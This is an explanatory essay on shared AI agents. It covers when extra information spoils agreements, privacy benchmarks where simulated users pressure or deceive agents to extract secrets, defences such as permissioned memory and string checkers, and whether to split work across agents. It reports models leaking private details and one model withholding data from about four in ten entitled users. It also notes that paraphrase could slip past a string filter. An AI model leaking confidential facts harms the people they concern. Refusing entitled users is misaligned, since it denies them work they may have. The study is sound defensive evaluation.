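The left side is what she expects to get if she makes an observation $o$ and then takes the best action $a$, and the right side is what she expects to get if she chooses without looking. The left side can't be smaller, because after looking she can still take the action she would have taken anyway, and she switches only if the observation makes another action look better.

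The argument requires that looking is free, that Ana maximises expected utility, and that she updates her probabilities in the standard way. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) extends the result to uncertain evidence, but *Can free evidence be bad?* (Bradley and Steele) shows that it can fail for people whose beliefs are too imprecise to express as single probabilities.

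The theorem also assumes that looking at information doesn't change how well each action turns out. This is reasonable when Ana looks at the result of a security test. It often fails when the value of her action depends on what Ben does, because Ben may act differently once he has the information or knows that Ana has it.

### When early news spoils an agreement

Suppose Ana and Ben have both applied for the same 100 hours of a contractor's time. The company will give all the hours to one of them, with equal chances, and they are about to agree that the winner will hand over half. The first hours matter most to each of them, so we can value $h$ hours at $\sqrt{h}$. Under the agreement, each is certain to get 50 hours, worth about 7.07.

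Their shared agent then reads the finance department's email and announces the winner before they have agreed. The winner no longer has a reason to share, so one gets $\sqrt{100} = 10$ and the other gets 0. Averaged over winning and losing, each can therefore expect only 5 when the announcement comes this early. The number of hours is the same, but the early news prevents them from insuring each other against losing.

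| Who learns the result before they agree | Ana expects | Ben expects |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 7.07 | 7.07 |
| Only Ana, in secret | 8.54 | 3.54 |
| Both | 5 | 5 |

If Ana learns the result in secret, she agrees to share only when she has lost. Good's theorem still holds for her, and Ben loses what she gains. But if Ben knows she has seen the email, he can work out that her willingness to share means he has won, so he refuses, and both are back to an expected 5. Ana would have been better off not looking, because she can't prove to Ben that she will ignore what she saw.

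Economists call this the Hirshleifer effect, although Jacques Drèze identified it earlier. *The Private and Social Value of Information* (Hirshleifer, 1971) compares a forecast that one person has with a forecast that everyone has. In its example, identical people will each have 200 units of corn next year with probability 0.6 and 80 units with probability 0.4. Without a forecast, each has an expected utility of 9.54. If only one person receives a perfect forecast, that person can trade on it and raise their expected utility to 10.21. If everyone receives it, prices adjust at once, nobody's consumption changes, and expected utility stays at 9.54.

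The result changes when people can also decide what to produce. Hirshleifer concludes that a public forecast then has social value because it lets them invest in whatever will pay off. *The Two Faces of Information* describes the same trade-off in an economy without insurance contracts. Public information helps people prepare for shocks on their own but makes it harder for them to share risks, so it can do harm even when it is free and accurate.

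A shared agent should consider whether people can use the news to make a better plan or only to back out of a deal. The security test result helps Ana and Ben choose a date, but the name of the contractor's new client doesn't help them use the hours better, at least until they have agreed. A binding agreement removes the danger of someone backing out, since the winner then has to share whatever is in the email. Such cases are probably much rarer in offices than ordinary breaches of confidence, but they show that sharing more information can be a mistake even when nobody has a secret.

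### How information travels through a shared agent

Ordinary breaches can happen at several points, most obviously in a reply, which in a group chat reaches everyone at once. *MuPPET* (Ruzzetti, Emde and colleagues, 2026) represents the problem as a grid with a row for each recipient and a column for each private fact. With 12 colleagues and five private facts, the agent has to get all 60 combinations right.

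An agent with memory can carry a fact from one conversation to another. Ana might tell the agent on Monday why she will be away, and the agent might use its note of the reason when it answers Ben on Thursday. If each person has their own agent, Ana's agent might include the reason in a message to Ben's agent, which then holds something that Ben shouldn't know.

A tool can also return more than the agent needs. A calendar search for free hours might return the title of Ana's appointment, which then stays in the text the model reads and perhaps in a log that her colleagues can open. Ruzzetti and colleagues cite earlier work on the AgentSCOPE benchmark, which found violations in such intermediate steps even when the final answer looked safe. A company that checks only the agent's replies would miss these violations.

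### What makes a disclosure improper

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out the most widely used account of such breaches, contextual integrity, in 2004. On this view, whether sharing a fact is proper depends on who sends it, who receives it, whom it is about, and the norms of the setting in which it was first shared, so no fact is private or public in itself. To arrange leave, Ana can properly tell the human resources department about her appointment. If the agent tells Ben about the appointment when he tries to book a meeting, the agent breaks the norms under which she shared it.

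An agent deciding what to tell someone must consider what the information will be used for as well as who may see it. Ben might be allowed to see Ana's full calendar, but it could still be inappropriate for him to use her appointments to decide who should lead a project. *PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand et al., 2026) therefore gives each fact in its benchmark two labels. One marks whether the fact is appropriate for the task, and the other lists the people who may legitimately have it.

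People don't always agree about the norms. Gupta and colleagues had IT experts check a sample of the labels, and the experts agreed with 86.5% of the appropriateness labels and 80.6% of the access labels. A company can settle such doubts with a written policy, but that policy could let managers read everything, and an access list would then permit any disclosure to a manager. Under contextual integrity, Ana would still have grounds to object, because she mentioned her appointment under different expectations.

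### Guarding a secret from people who ask for it

In the access-control scenario of Muses-Bench, the agent controls access to a resource, such as a salary database, and has an explicit list of people who may see it. Access doesn't depend on rank. Simulated users talk to the agent for up to ten rounds. In some versions, users who aren't on the list simply ask for access. In others, they falsely claim to have permission, pressure the agent or play a role.

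Yang and colleagues report two scores. Privacy is the percentage of unauthorised people from whom the agent kept the secret, and utility is the percentage of authorised people who got what they asked for. An agent that refuses everybody scores 100 on privacy and 0 on utility.

| Model | Privacy | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 99.9 | 60.4 |
| GLM-5.3 | 98.1 | 92.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.2 | 94.8 |
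| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91.1 | 84.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.3 | 97.5 |

GPT-5.6-Sol almost never gave the secret away, but it also withheld it from about four in ten of the people who were entitled to it. The privacy score alone would not show this over-refusal. Scores for protecting the secret and for sharing it with entitled people often move in opposite directions, but GLM-5.3 did better than Claude Sonnet 5 on both.

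Privacy scores usually fell as the conversation went on. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 99.7 in the first round and 91.1 in the tenth, so a single-question test would have made it look almost perfect. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 98.6 to 77.8, Gemini-3-Pro lost less than a point, and GPT-5.2 stayed at 100. These averages understate how often models leak information. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its final score of 77.8, leaked to at least one person in 36% of the conversations.

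Yang and colleagues then removed the other people and reran the same conversations with one person at a time.

| Model | Privacy, others present | Privacy, alone | Utility, others present | Utility, alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 78.3 | 89.6 | 97.4 | 100.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100.0 | 68.1 | 60.3 | 99.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 98.2 | 94.0 | 55.1 | 63.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | 96.9 | 88.5 | 89.6 | 98.8 |

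All four models served authorised people better in one-on-one conversations than in shared ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also protected secret information better one-on-one, but the other three models protected it worse. GPT-5.2 leaked secret information in 32% of its one-on-one conversations with the attacker and in none of the shared conversations.

Yang and colleagues suggest that the presence of legitimate users helps these three models keep to the policy. For GPT-5.2, a simpler explanation fits equally well. It was more willing to answer everybody when it was alone with a requester, so it served nearly all the authorised people but also a third of the unauthorised ones. Its perfect privacy score when other users were present may owe more to a general reluctance to answer than to a good grasp of the list of authorised people.

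The control counts a leak when a reply contains a listed marker of the secret, so it could miss a paraphrase. Still, the privacy results seem steadier than those for scheduling meetings. When Yang and colleagues used a different model to play the users, privacy scores changed by about five points at most for the three models they retested, and none of the changes was clearly different from zero.

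### Leaks that nobody asked for

Most colleagues aren't trying to trick the agent, and PiSAs covers only cases where everyone cooperates. Its 265 scenarios come from nine kinds of task in fields such as healthcare, aviation and public administration. In each scenario, a team shares a system that has to make one decision. For example, a hospital coordinator must decide where a patient should go next. A physician may report that the patient is stable, a physiotherapist that he needs help with walking, and a social worker that he has support at home. These facts and the hospital's rules determine the right answer.

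The scenarios also contain facts that the system shouldn't use. Some are distractors, which look relevant but don't matter under the rules. Others are private details attached to a necessary fact, such as the medical reason why someone is busy from ten to eleven. The rest are personal facts unrelated to the task. The system can always reach the right decision without them.

Gupta and colleagues tested eight models in three arrangements. In the first, a single agent sees everything. In the other two, each person has an agent that starts with only that person's information, and the agents exchange messages either through a coordinator or directly. All the models had a strict instruction to protect privacy. The table shows results for two of the models, in percent.

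| Model and arrangement | Inappropriate facts passed on | Facts exposed to the wrong person | Necessary facts gathered | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1, single agent | 40.3 | 100 | 98.7 | 83.3 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, coordinator | 18.1 | 13.0 | 82.9 | 71.2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, direct messages | 11.4 | 10.2 | 67.5 | 71.1 |
| GPT-6-Astra, single agent | 19.3 | 100 | 90.6 | 76.3 |
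| GPT-6-Astra, coordinator | 15.6 | 16.6 | 78.4 | 33.7 |
| GPT-6-Astra, direct messages | 11.9 | 13.1 | 69.4 | 41.9 |

Across the eight models, a single agent passed on an average of 36.8% of the facts it should have withheld. Separate agents passed on 26.4% when they used a coordinator and 19.0% when they messaged each other directly. Much of this reduction came from sharing less information of every kind. The separate agents also failed to collect facts they needed, and GPT-6-Astra's share of correct decisions fell by more than a third.

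Strict scoring makes some of these figures look worse than they are. The 100% for a single agent is true by definition, because Gupta and colleagues count every fact as exposed when all users share one agent, whether or not the agent tells anyone. A fact counts as passed on if it is passed on in any of three attempts. For the single agent, a fact also counts if it appears in the summary the agent uses to make its decision, even if no person reads that summary. In the overall failure rate of 80% to 100%, a run counts as a failure if even one fact is stray or missing.

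The leak rate varied widely by type of fact. With GPT-5.6-Sol as the single agent, only 0.2% of unrelated personal facts leaked, but 35.7% of attached private details and 42.9% of distractors did. To answer Ben, the model would need to tell him that Ana is busy until eleven without giving the reason that came with it, and it had trouble separating the two.

*MuPPET* tests the same skill in group chats. Ruzzetti and colleagues generated 562 workplace conversations in English, with teams of 20. The assistant speaks for one employee. Its notes from earlier conversations mix private details, such as a chronic illness, with practical preferences, such as a wish to avoid extra work. At the end, a colleague asks a question that the assistant could answer from the preferences alone. A language model then judges whether the reply reveals anything private and whether it uses any of the helpful information.

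Without special instructions, all seven models leaked often. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 39% of conversations, GPT-5.5 in 49%, and the small open-weight models in 58% to 69%. A company that runs a small model on its own computers to keep data in-house may therefore expose more of it to colleagues. These rates may be somewhat too high, because any disclosure counts as a leak, even if the person would be happy for their team to know.

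Ruzzetti and colleagues also compared group conversations with private ones. In both, they told the model that the employee didn't want to share the sensitive information with whoever would read the reply. Six of the seven models leaked more in the group. GPT-5.5's leak rate rose from 14% in private to 27% in the group, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 10% to 23%.

This seems to contradict the Muses-Bench control, where three of four models were more discreet when other people were present, but the tasks differ. In Muses-Bench, the model has an explicit list, and the other people include legitimate users of the resource. In *MuPPET*, the model must write one reply that suits everybody, and the private detail is mixed in with the information it needs. Neither result supports a general rule that groups are safer or more dangerous than private chats.

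To find out why the models leaked secrets, Ruzzetti and colleagues asked them simpler questions about 200 of the conversations, such as who was taking part, who already knew the secret, and whether it was suitable for the whole group. When the Llama models leaked, they had mostly also lost track of the participants. The two frontier models mostly either misjudged what was suitable for the group or leaked despite answering every question correctly, which better knowledge of the norms wouldn't fix.

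### Instructions and separate sessions

The easiest remedy is to tell the model to be careful. Ruzzetti and colleagues tested general privacy instructions at three levels of strictness, and PrivacyChecker, a procedure that takes the model through the privacy decision in explicit steps. Each cell gives the percentage of replies that leaked information, then the percentage that were useful.

| Model | No instructions | Strictest instructions | PrivacyChecker |
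|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 49.0 / 82.0 | 9.3 / 65.8 | 12.9 / 71.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.1 / 74.9 | 9.2 / 65.8 | 17.9 / 73.7 |
| Qwen3 14B | 64.5 / 81.1 | 51.4 / 77.4 | 31.1 / 74.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 58.3 / 67.3 | 54.4 / 63.7 | 22.2 / 50.4 |

Strict instructions worked well against leaks in the frontier models but made them less helpful, and they did little for the small models. PrivacyChecker more than halved Gemini 2.5 Pro's leaks and lowered its usefulness by only about one point, so it seems the better starting point for that model. Even with it, the model leaks in roughly one of every six replies, which is too many for medical details.

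A company could instead give each person a separate session. This stops Ben from reading Ana's conversation, but the agent may still reveal her information to him if every session can reach the same files. In the Muses-Bench control, GPT-5.2 leaked far more when it was alone with an unauthorised person. Separate sessions are much safer if Ben's session can't load Ana's data, but PiSAs shows that dividing the data also leads to missing facts.

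### Memory with permissions

A shared memory can supply those missing facts, but it also creates a new way for information to leak. Gupta and colleagues gave each of the separate GPT-5.6-Sol agents a private store, plus a common store that all of them could read. The share of necessary facts the agents gathered rose by 14 to 25 percentage points. Under the strict privacy instruction, the share of inappropriate facts in their messages fell from 9.9% to 6.4%. But the share of facts exposed to the wrong person rose from 15–28%, depending on the instructions, to 36–50%. The agents wrote to each other less because they read the same information in the common store instead.

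That store had no access rules. Yang and colleagues cite work by Rezazadeh and colleagues (2025) that adds changing permissions to a shared memory. The basic idea is for software to record with each item $m$ the set $R(m)$ of people who may read it. When the agent prepares a reply for an audience $G$, the software loads the item only if everyone in the audience may read it:

$$G \subseteq R(m).$$

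If the agent combines two items into a new note, only people who could read both may read the note:

$$R(\text{note}) = R(m_1) \cap R(m_2).$$

Suppose the whole team may know that Ana is away on Tuesday, but only Ana and human resources may know that the reason is an appointment. If the agent stores the absence and the reason as separate items, it can tell Ben about the absence without seeing the reason while it writes to him. If it stores both in one sentence, the software has to hide the whole sentence from Ben, and he may book the meeting for Tuesday.

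So the permissions work only if the agent separates what it may share from what it must keep private, and PiSAs shows that models often leave the private reason attached. When Gupta and colleagues supplied a cleaned-up version of each necessary fact and a label marking what was private, violations fell substantially. They point out that this assumes somebody has already made the judgment the agent was supposed to make. A company could make that judgment once in advance for calendars and staff records, where the fields are already separate, but this is harder for free conversation.

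### Checks outside the model

Software can also inspect what the agent is about to send. Gupta and colleagues used PrivacyChecker to filter the single agent's output. With GPT-5.6-Sol, the share of inappropriate facts passed on fell from 24.8% to about 6%, but the share of necessary facts passed on also fell, from 97% to 78%. Such a filter still relies on a language model's judgment.

Fan, Nie and Dai (2026), in *Harness-MU*, use ordinary code for the final check. Their system surrounds the model with four parts:

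- The gatekeeper looks up who has permission to see the protected resource.
- The mediator, a language model, decides how to treat each person, for example to grant a request or to refuse politely and offer other help.
- For each person, a separate worker writes the reply and sees only that person's conversation.
- The compliance checker searches each reply to an unauthorised person for a list of secret strings, and replaces the reply with a fixed refusal if it finds one.

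Fan and colleagues compared this with the standard Muses-Bench agent on four models. The table shows their scores converted to a scale of 0 to 100.

| Model | Privacy, standard agent | Privacy, before the checker | Privacy, after the checker | Utility, standard agent | Utility, Harness-MU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 92.6 | 93.2 | 100 | 59.7 | 98.9 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 100 | 99.8 | 100 | 71.5 | 99.2 |
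| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 94.0 | 93.9 | 100 | 69.7 | 99.1 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 99.5 | 98.9 | 100 | 25.7 | 58.9 |

The perfect privacy scores are weaker evidence than they seem for Fan and colleagues' claim that the resulting boundaries are unbreakable. The checker removes any reply that contains a listed string, and the privacy score counts a leak only if a reply contains one, so the score will be 100 as long as the code works. If the secret is a salary of 182,000 dollars, a reply that says "a little over 180 thousand" could get past the checker and not be counted as a leak.

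Before the checker was applied, privacy was almost the same as with the standard agent, so separate workers and explicit instructions to refuse did not measurably improve confidentiality. Some workers still produced listed strings for people who shouldn't see them, so either those workers could access the protected text or the strings also appear in harmless replies.

The gain in utility is more convincing. The checker didn't affect it, so it must come from the other parts of the system. It probably arises partly because the mediator has already told the worker whether to grant or refuse, so the worker no longer has to decide who is authorised. This fits the finding that models serve authorised people better when no one else is present.

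Someone must specify in advance who may see the resource and which strings are secret. That is realistic for a password or a customer number but not for the reason behind Ana's absence, which she could word in many ways. The system also needs more computing. With five people and ten rounds, the standard agent makes ten model calls, whereas *Harness-MU* can make 50 plus the mediator's. Because the workers run in parallel, replies took 11% less time in a test with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but the total amount of text was much larger. Fan and colleagues haven't tested the system with real people or unclear delegation. Their simulated attacker changed its approach from turn to turn, but they leave tests against stronger adaptive attackers to future work.

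A sensible deployment would combine these remedies, using string checks for passwords and account numbers, and permissions in memory for records with clear fields. Only the remaining secrets, mostly things people say in conversation, should depend on the model's discretion. The company should also check how the agent words its refusals, since these can reveal information. If the agent tells Ben, "Only the HR director can see the file on Ana's leave," Ben learns that the file exists. Fan and colleagues therefore tell their workers not to name other users or explain why access is restricted.

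Ana and Ben are both entitled to read the finance department's email, so permissions would not have protected their agreement about the contractor. They would need a rule about timing, such as an instruction to keep the email closed until both have signed. It would be better for them to give that instruction than for the agent to decide on its own to withhold the result. The software should also prevent the agent from reading the email until then, because an agent that knows the winner while helping them draft the agreement could accidentally reveal the result.

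## Deciding whether to divide the work among several agents

A company could have a second agent read the finance department's email so that the agent drafting Ana and Ben's agreement never sees it. Confidentiality is a good reason to use two agents, but designers more often divide work because they expect a better result. They assume that an agent with a small, clear job will do it well, and that good work on every part makes a good whole. The second assumption can fail because an agent can do its part correctly and still leave out something another agent needs. This can happen even when all the agents share one goal and have no others, as in every example in this section.

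In Anthropic's Research feature, a footnote that a subagent leaves out of its summary can't affect the orchestrator's answer. A single agent that read every source would have the footnote in its context, but might overlook it among hundreds of thousands of other tokens. Whether to divide the work depends largely on which approach would lose more of the information that matters to the answer.

### What a summary cannot add

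The case against dividing starts from a result in information theory. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, write $Y$ for the correct answer, $C$ for everything in a single agent's context, and $M$ for the messages that agents pass on. The agents write $M$ from $C$, so the data-processing inequality applies:

$$I(Y;C) \ge I(Y;M).$$

$I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A summary can hold no more information about the answer than the text it summarises.

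The same holds for error rates. An agent with the full context could write the summary itself and answer from it alone, as a reader of the summary would. It would be right as often as that reader, so its best strategy must be at least as accurate.

Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, prove a version of this for whole networks of agents. In their model, the agents share some material, such as the user's request and retrieved documents, and each may also receive an outside signal, such as a tool's output. They send messages along a graph without loops, and the last agent chooses an action. Without new outside signals, no such network can have a lower expected loss than a single decision maker who has the same information and uses it optimally. Planners, workers, critics and reviewers often share one prompt and one set of documents,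 so they mostly rework the same evidence.

How much a summary loses depends on the decision it is used for. Suppose a test report puts the chance of a successful March launch at 90%, 60%, 40% or 10%, with each figure equally likely. A subagent reads the report and tells the orchestrator only "likely" or "unlikely". If the orchestrator just has to guess whether the launch will succeed, it loses nothing, because it would make the same guess from the full report.

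But suppose a successful launch earns 1 million dollars and a failed one costs 4 million. An agent that reads the report launches only when the probability of success is 90%, for an expected gain of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.5 million. "Likely" covers both 90% and 60%, so the orchestrator takes it to mean 75%, at which a launch would lose 0.25 million on average. The orchestrator therefore never launches and gains nothing from the report. Ao and colleagues express such losses as the distance between the probabilities that the message supports and those that the full information supports. Under the Brier score, a common scoring rule, the loss is the average squared difference, here 0.15² = 0.0225.

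Both arguments rest on assumptions that may not hold for real agents. Tran and Kiela assume that the single agent uses its context perfectly, and the network theorem assumes an ideal decision maker that can take in unlimited information. Both arguments also hold the available information fixed. A subagent that runs a program or queries a database adds new information, though a single agent with the same tool could do the same. Both also assume that the single agent is allowed to see everything. When Gupta and colleagues gave each person a separate agent, those agents leaked less than a single agent but missed facts they needed. A company that can't let one agent read all the files has to accept that its agents will miss some facts they need.

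Tran and Kiela tested their argument on questions that require several facts in succession. Using four models, they compared a single agent with five multi-agent arrangements, including a chain of workers and a debate, and gave each system the same total number of thinking tokens. With 500 tokens, the single agent averaged 39.0% correct, debate 38.0% and the chain 37.6%. The single agent was clearly behind only with 100 tokens, which is too few for useful reasoning. At all larger budgets, it was the best system or statistically indistinguishable from the best. Token use was imperfectly matched for the Gemini models, because the visible thinking in a single call stopped well short of the budget, while several calls together produced more.

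### When a long context costs more than handoffs

Models can perform worse when their context is long. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) cites a test in which 11 of 13 models scored less than half as high with 32,000 tokens of context as with a short context. GPT-4o, now an old model, fell from 99.3 to 69.7. A fresh agent with a short context avoids this problem, but it depends on a handoff, the transfer of a task from one agent to another through a message or summary.

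Anchan and Sen weigh the two costs with the example of an agent that reconciles a ledger, one transaction per step. The numbers are illustrative. The task statement takes 1,000 tokens and each transaction adds 400, so a single agent has $c = 1000 + 400t$ tokens in its context at step $t$. The log-loss of a step is minus the natural logarithm of its chance of success. It is convenient because log-losses add up where probabilities multiply. The model sets it at

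$$g(c) = 0.002 + 0.000005\,c.$$

The chance of failure is then about 0.9% at the first step, 5% at the 22nd and 19% at the 100th. Over $L$ steps, the single agent's total log-loss is

$$G_{\text{one}}(L) = 0.007L + 0.001L(L+1).$$

Now suppose a fresh agent handles every transaction. The first has a log-loss of 0.009. Each later agent starts from a 300-token summary, so it has 1,700 tokens in its context and a log-loss of 0.0105. The handoff adds 0.02, equivalent to a 2% chance that the summary's omissions spoil the step. The total is

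$$G_{\text{fresh}}(L) = 0.009 + 0.0305(L-1).$$

The chance of getting the whole ledger right is $e^{-G}$. The last column of the table shows a compromise in which each agent handles five transactions.

| Transactions | One agent | Fresh agent for each | Fresh agent every five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 93.7% | 87.7% | 93.7% |
| 10 | 83.5% | 75.3% | 85.4% |
| 22 | 51.7% | 52.2% | 68.0% |
| 50 | 5.5% | 22.2% | 40.8% |
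| 100 | 0.002% | 4.8% | 16.2% |

From the 12th transaction on, the next step costs the single agent more than it costs a fresh one. By then the chain has already paid for eleven handoffs, and it takes until the 22nd transaction to make up for them. If $\lambda$ is the increase in log-loss per token, $k$ the tokens added per step, $s$ the length of the summary and $h$ the cost of a handoff, a fresh agent at every step wins when

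$$L > \frac{2(h + \lambda s)}{\lambda k}.$$

Here the right side is 21.5. If the loss per handoff were 0.05 instead of 0.02, the chain would first do better than a single agent at 52 transactions. If accuracy didn't depend on context length, the chain would never do better, which is consistent with the theorems against dividing the work.

Handing off after every transaction is wasteful, though. For long tasks, the best number of steps per agent is about $\sqrt{2h/(\lambda k)}$, or 4.5 in this example. If each agent handles five transactions, the chain beats the single agent from the eighth transaction onward.

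The advantage comes from the fresh context, which a single agent could also get by writing the same note, clearing its context and continuing from the note. Anchan and Sen treat an agent that resets its context as equivalent to a chain of agents, so part of the argument for using several agents is an argument for managing one agent's context better.

### A test of the ledger model

Anchan and Sen then ran a ledger task with gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model. Some transactions refer to earlier ones. For example, a release returns money that another transaction put on hold three to twelve steps earlier, but it includes only the hold's identifier, not the amount. An agent that starts from a note can process the release only if the note includes the amount.

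They first measured how often a single agent failed at a step, which rose from 2.7% with contexts below 2,000 tokens to 71% above 36,000. To measure how much a handoff hurt performance, they ran the same five transactions from the full history and from a note. They used only these measurements to predict how often one agent and a chain with five transactions per agent would succeed, then ran both on 100 ledgers of each length.

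| Transactions | One agent, predicted | One agent, observed | Chain, predicted | Chain, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 46% | 50% | 61% | 69% |
| 50 | 1% | 6% | 27% | 24% |
| 100 | 0% | 0% | 7% | 11% |

These rates exclude percentage fees, because an agent that starts from a wrong balance gets the fee wrong even if its arithmetic is right. The chain also did better on the final balance alone, 64% to 49% at 20 transactions and 18% to 4% at 50.

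No prediction was off by more than nine points, but the test is less conclusive than that suggests. The model's estimate of the crossover was ten transactions, with an uncertainty range of 6 to 27, and the shortest ledger had 20, so the test never covered the range in which a single agent should do better. The 95% interval for the handoff cost runs from −0.10 to 0.18, so the data don't show that this cost is above zero. Anchan and Sen also settled the details of the analysis after all the runs had finished. Finally, the task doesn't require a language model, since a short program could keep a running balance without error.

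A separate experiment by Anchan and Sen with the same model suggests trying simpler repairs first. They put up to about 63,000 tokens of irrelevant text in front of arithmetic problems. The share of wrong numbers barely changed, from 5.5% to 6.0%, but the share of replies without the required answer line rose from 0% to 25.5%. Nearly all of those replies still had the right number. The model had stopped following an instruction at the top of a long prompt, so repeating the instruction next to the question may work as well as using a fresh agent, although Anchan and Sen didn't test this.

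### What has to cross the boundary

The ledger model gives every handoff the same cost, but the cost depends on what the next agent needs to know. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?*, describe the gain from a handoff as

$$G = H(C \mid M) - \beta\,\Delta(M).$$

$C$ is the earlier agent's context and $M$ is the message it passes on. $H(C \mid M)$ is how much information the message leaves out, $\Delta(M)$ is how much information relevant to the next subtask is lost, and $\beta$ is the weight given to that loss. If a message leaves out 1,000 bits and loses 10 relevant ones, the handoff helps as long as $\beta$ is below 100. Yu and colleagues argue that $\beta$ is larger for stronger models, which are better at ignoring irrelevant text and so gain less from having it removed.

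An experiment tested this by comparing two systems that split a task into the same subtasks. Each step received everything that came before in one system, and only a compressed message in the other. Across 18 comparisons with three models, the compressed messages consistently helped when they kept nearly everything the next step needed, especially for weaker models. When they lost relevant information, the gains shrank or turned into losses, especially for stronger models. Using the same subtasks in both systems separates the effect of short contexts from that of having a plan, which many comparisons mix up. The formula is less useful for prediction, because $\beta$ stands for a model's ability and can't be determined in advance.

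A message can also contain enough information for the next agent but not for a later one. In the ledger task, an agent that processes a deposit needs only the current balance. If it then passes on only the balance, an agent that must release a hold eight steps later won't know the amount of the hold. Anchan and Sen therefore asked for notes with the balance, every open hold, and the last twelve transactions.

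When the complete state of a task is short, agents can pass on all of it. Meyerson and colleagues, whose work Anchan and Sen cite, solved a million-step puzzle without an error by giving each step to fresh agents and having them vote. Each handoff included the position of every disk, so no information was lost. Even a one-in-a-million chance of losing information at each handoff would have reduced the chance of finishing to about 37%.

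The strongest evidence that dividing the work helps at a similar cost comes from an audit by Jwalapuram and colleagues, which Anchan and Sen also discuss. The task involves several investors' transactions, embedded in long tables of prices. Experts designed a system that gave each investor separate agents. GPT-5 scored 96.5 with this design, compared with 57.0 for a vote among independent attempts, and the cost rose from $478 to $555. Frameworks that choose the division automatically gained at most 6.6 points and cost about two to five times as much. The older GPT-4o gained only half a point from the experts' design. Ordinary code coordinated the agents in that design, which may account for part of GPT-5's gain.

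### Which tasks gained from more agents

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) ran a broader comparison of 260 configurations, which combined nine models and six benchmarks with either a single agent or one of four kinds of team. In one kind of team, the agents work independently and a program joins their outputs. In the other three, the agents answer to an orchestrator, message each other, or do both. The table shows, for four of the benchmarks, the relative change in success compared with a single agent.

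| Task | Single agent's success | Independent | Orchestrator | Messages between agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% | +74.5% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% | +9.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% | +5.6% |
| Sequential planning | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% | −41.5% |

Success on financial analysis rose from 34.9% to 63.1%, a relative increase of 80.8%. A single agent searched the news, then company filings, then followed up leads one at a time, whereas a team could search several sources at once. Parallel search can bring in material that a single agent wouldn't reach within its limits, so the theorem about networks that receive no new signals doesn't rule out a gain here.

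The planning tasks come from the game Minecraft. To build a wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the blocks into place and crafts the wall. The team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check an inventory that everyone could already see, and a third to craft the wall. The first two jobs were unnecessary, and the messages about them used part of the budget.

Giving agents separate tools is a weaker reason to divide the work than it may seem. Each specialised agent has fewer tools to learn about, but Kim and colleagues found that coordination tended to be more of a drawback on tasks with many tools, such as office work with 16. They suggest that each agent's share of a fixed budget becomes too small for it to use the tools well.

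They also report that adding agents tends to lower performance once a single agent succeeds more than 45% of the time. A high success rate leaves less to gain, so the figure is sensible as a warning, but not as a cutoff. On the office tasks, the single agent succeeded 62.9% of the time, and agents that messaged each other still did 5.6% better. With only six benchmarks, the effect of a high starting score is also hard to separate from the effect of the kind of task. The planning tasks, for example, might suit a single agent however often it succeeds.

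The full statistical model explains about 37% of the variation in results not used to fit it (cross-validated $R^2$ = 0.373). It was better at choosing between arrangements, identifying the best one for 87% of the configurations that Kim and colleagues had held back. A company could use it to decide which arrangement to try first, but it can't accurately predict how well that arrangement will perform. The language models tested are also at least a generation old now.

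In the study, independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times and teams with an orchestrator 4.4 times. These trace-level figures estimate, from the text the agents produced, how much extra work coordination failures caused. The task-level figure, which is the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's, is about 1.1 to 1.3. A single agent failed 43% of planning tasks, so a team could not fail 17 times as often. Independent agents failed 83% of those tasks, which is 1.9 times as often. Both measures favour teams in which somebody checks the work, but only the task-level one measures how many more tasks will fail.

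### Comparing at equal cost

Kim and colleagues matched the maximum number of iterations but not the number of tokens or the price. Many other studies compare a team with a single attempt by one model, although five agents that debate for three rounds make about fifteen calls. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) cites an example from Choi and colleagues in which a single attempt averaged 67.0% correct and a debate among five agents scored 71.5%, but a majority vote on the five agents' first answers, before any debate, scored 74.7% with fewer calls than the debate.

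Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found the same problem across nine published studies. A team beat a single attempt in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of these it no longer won when the single model had several independent attempts. Most of those 53 wins could have been due to chance. Teams failed to win in 74% of all comparisons with repeated sampling or a matched budget. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so these figures don't show how often teams help in the literature as a whole.

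*At Equal Inference Cost* (Dylan, Brennan and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of planner, executor and critic on 134 simulated household tasks. Every role used the same small model, and both designs could use the same number of model calls to improve their prompts. The team then solved 76.9% of the tasks and the single agent 75.4%, a difference of two tasks that could easily be chance. By the end of the tuning, the planner's and critic's prompts were empty.

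The title overstates how evenly matched the two designs were, because only the budget for improving the prompts was the same. The team had no clear advantage even though it used 1.8 times as many calls per task in the final test. However, it had three prompts to improve, so it got fewer trials out of the same tuning budget. Dylan and colleagues therefore ran another version that allowed the team two to three times as many calls for tuning, and both designs scored 73.9%. The study used one small model and 134 tasks, so it can't rule out a modest benefit from using a team.

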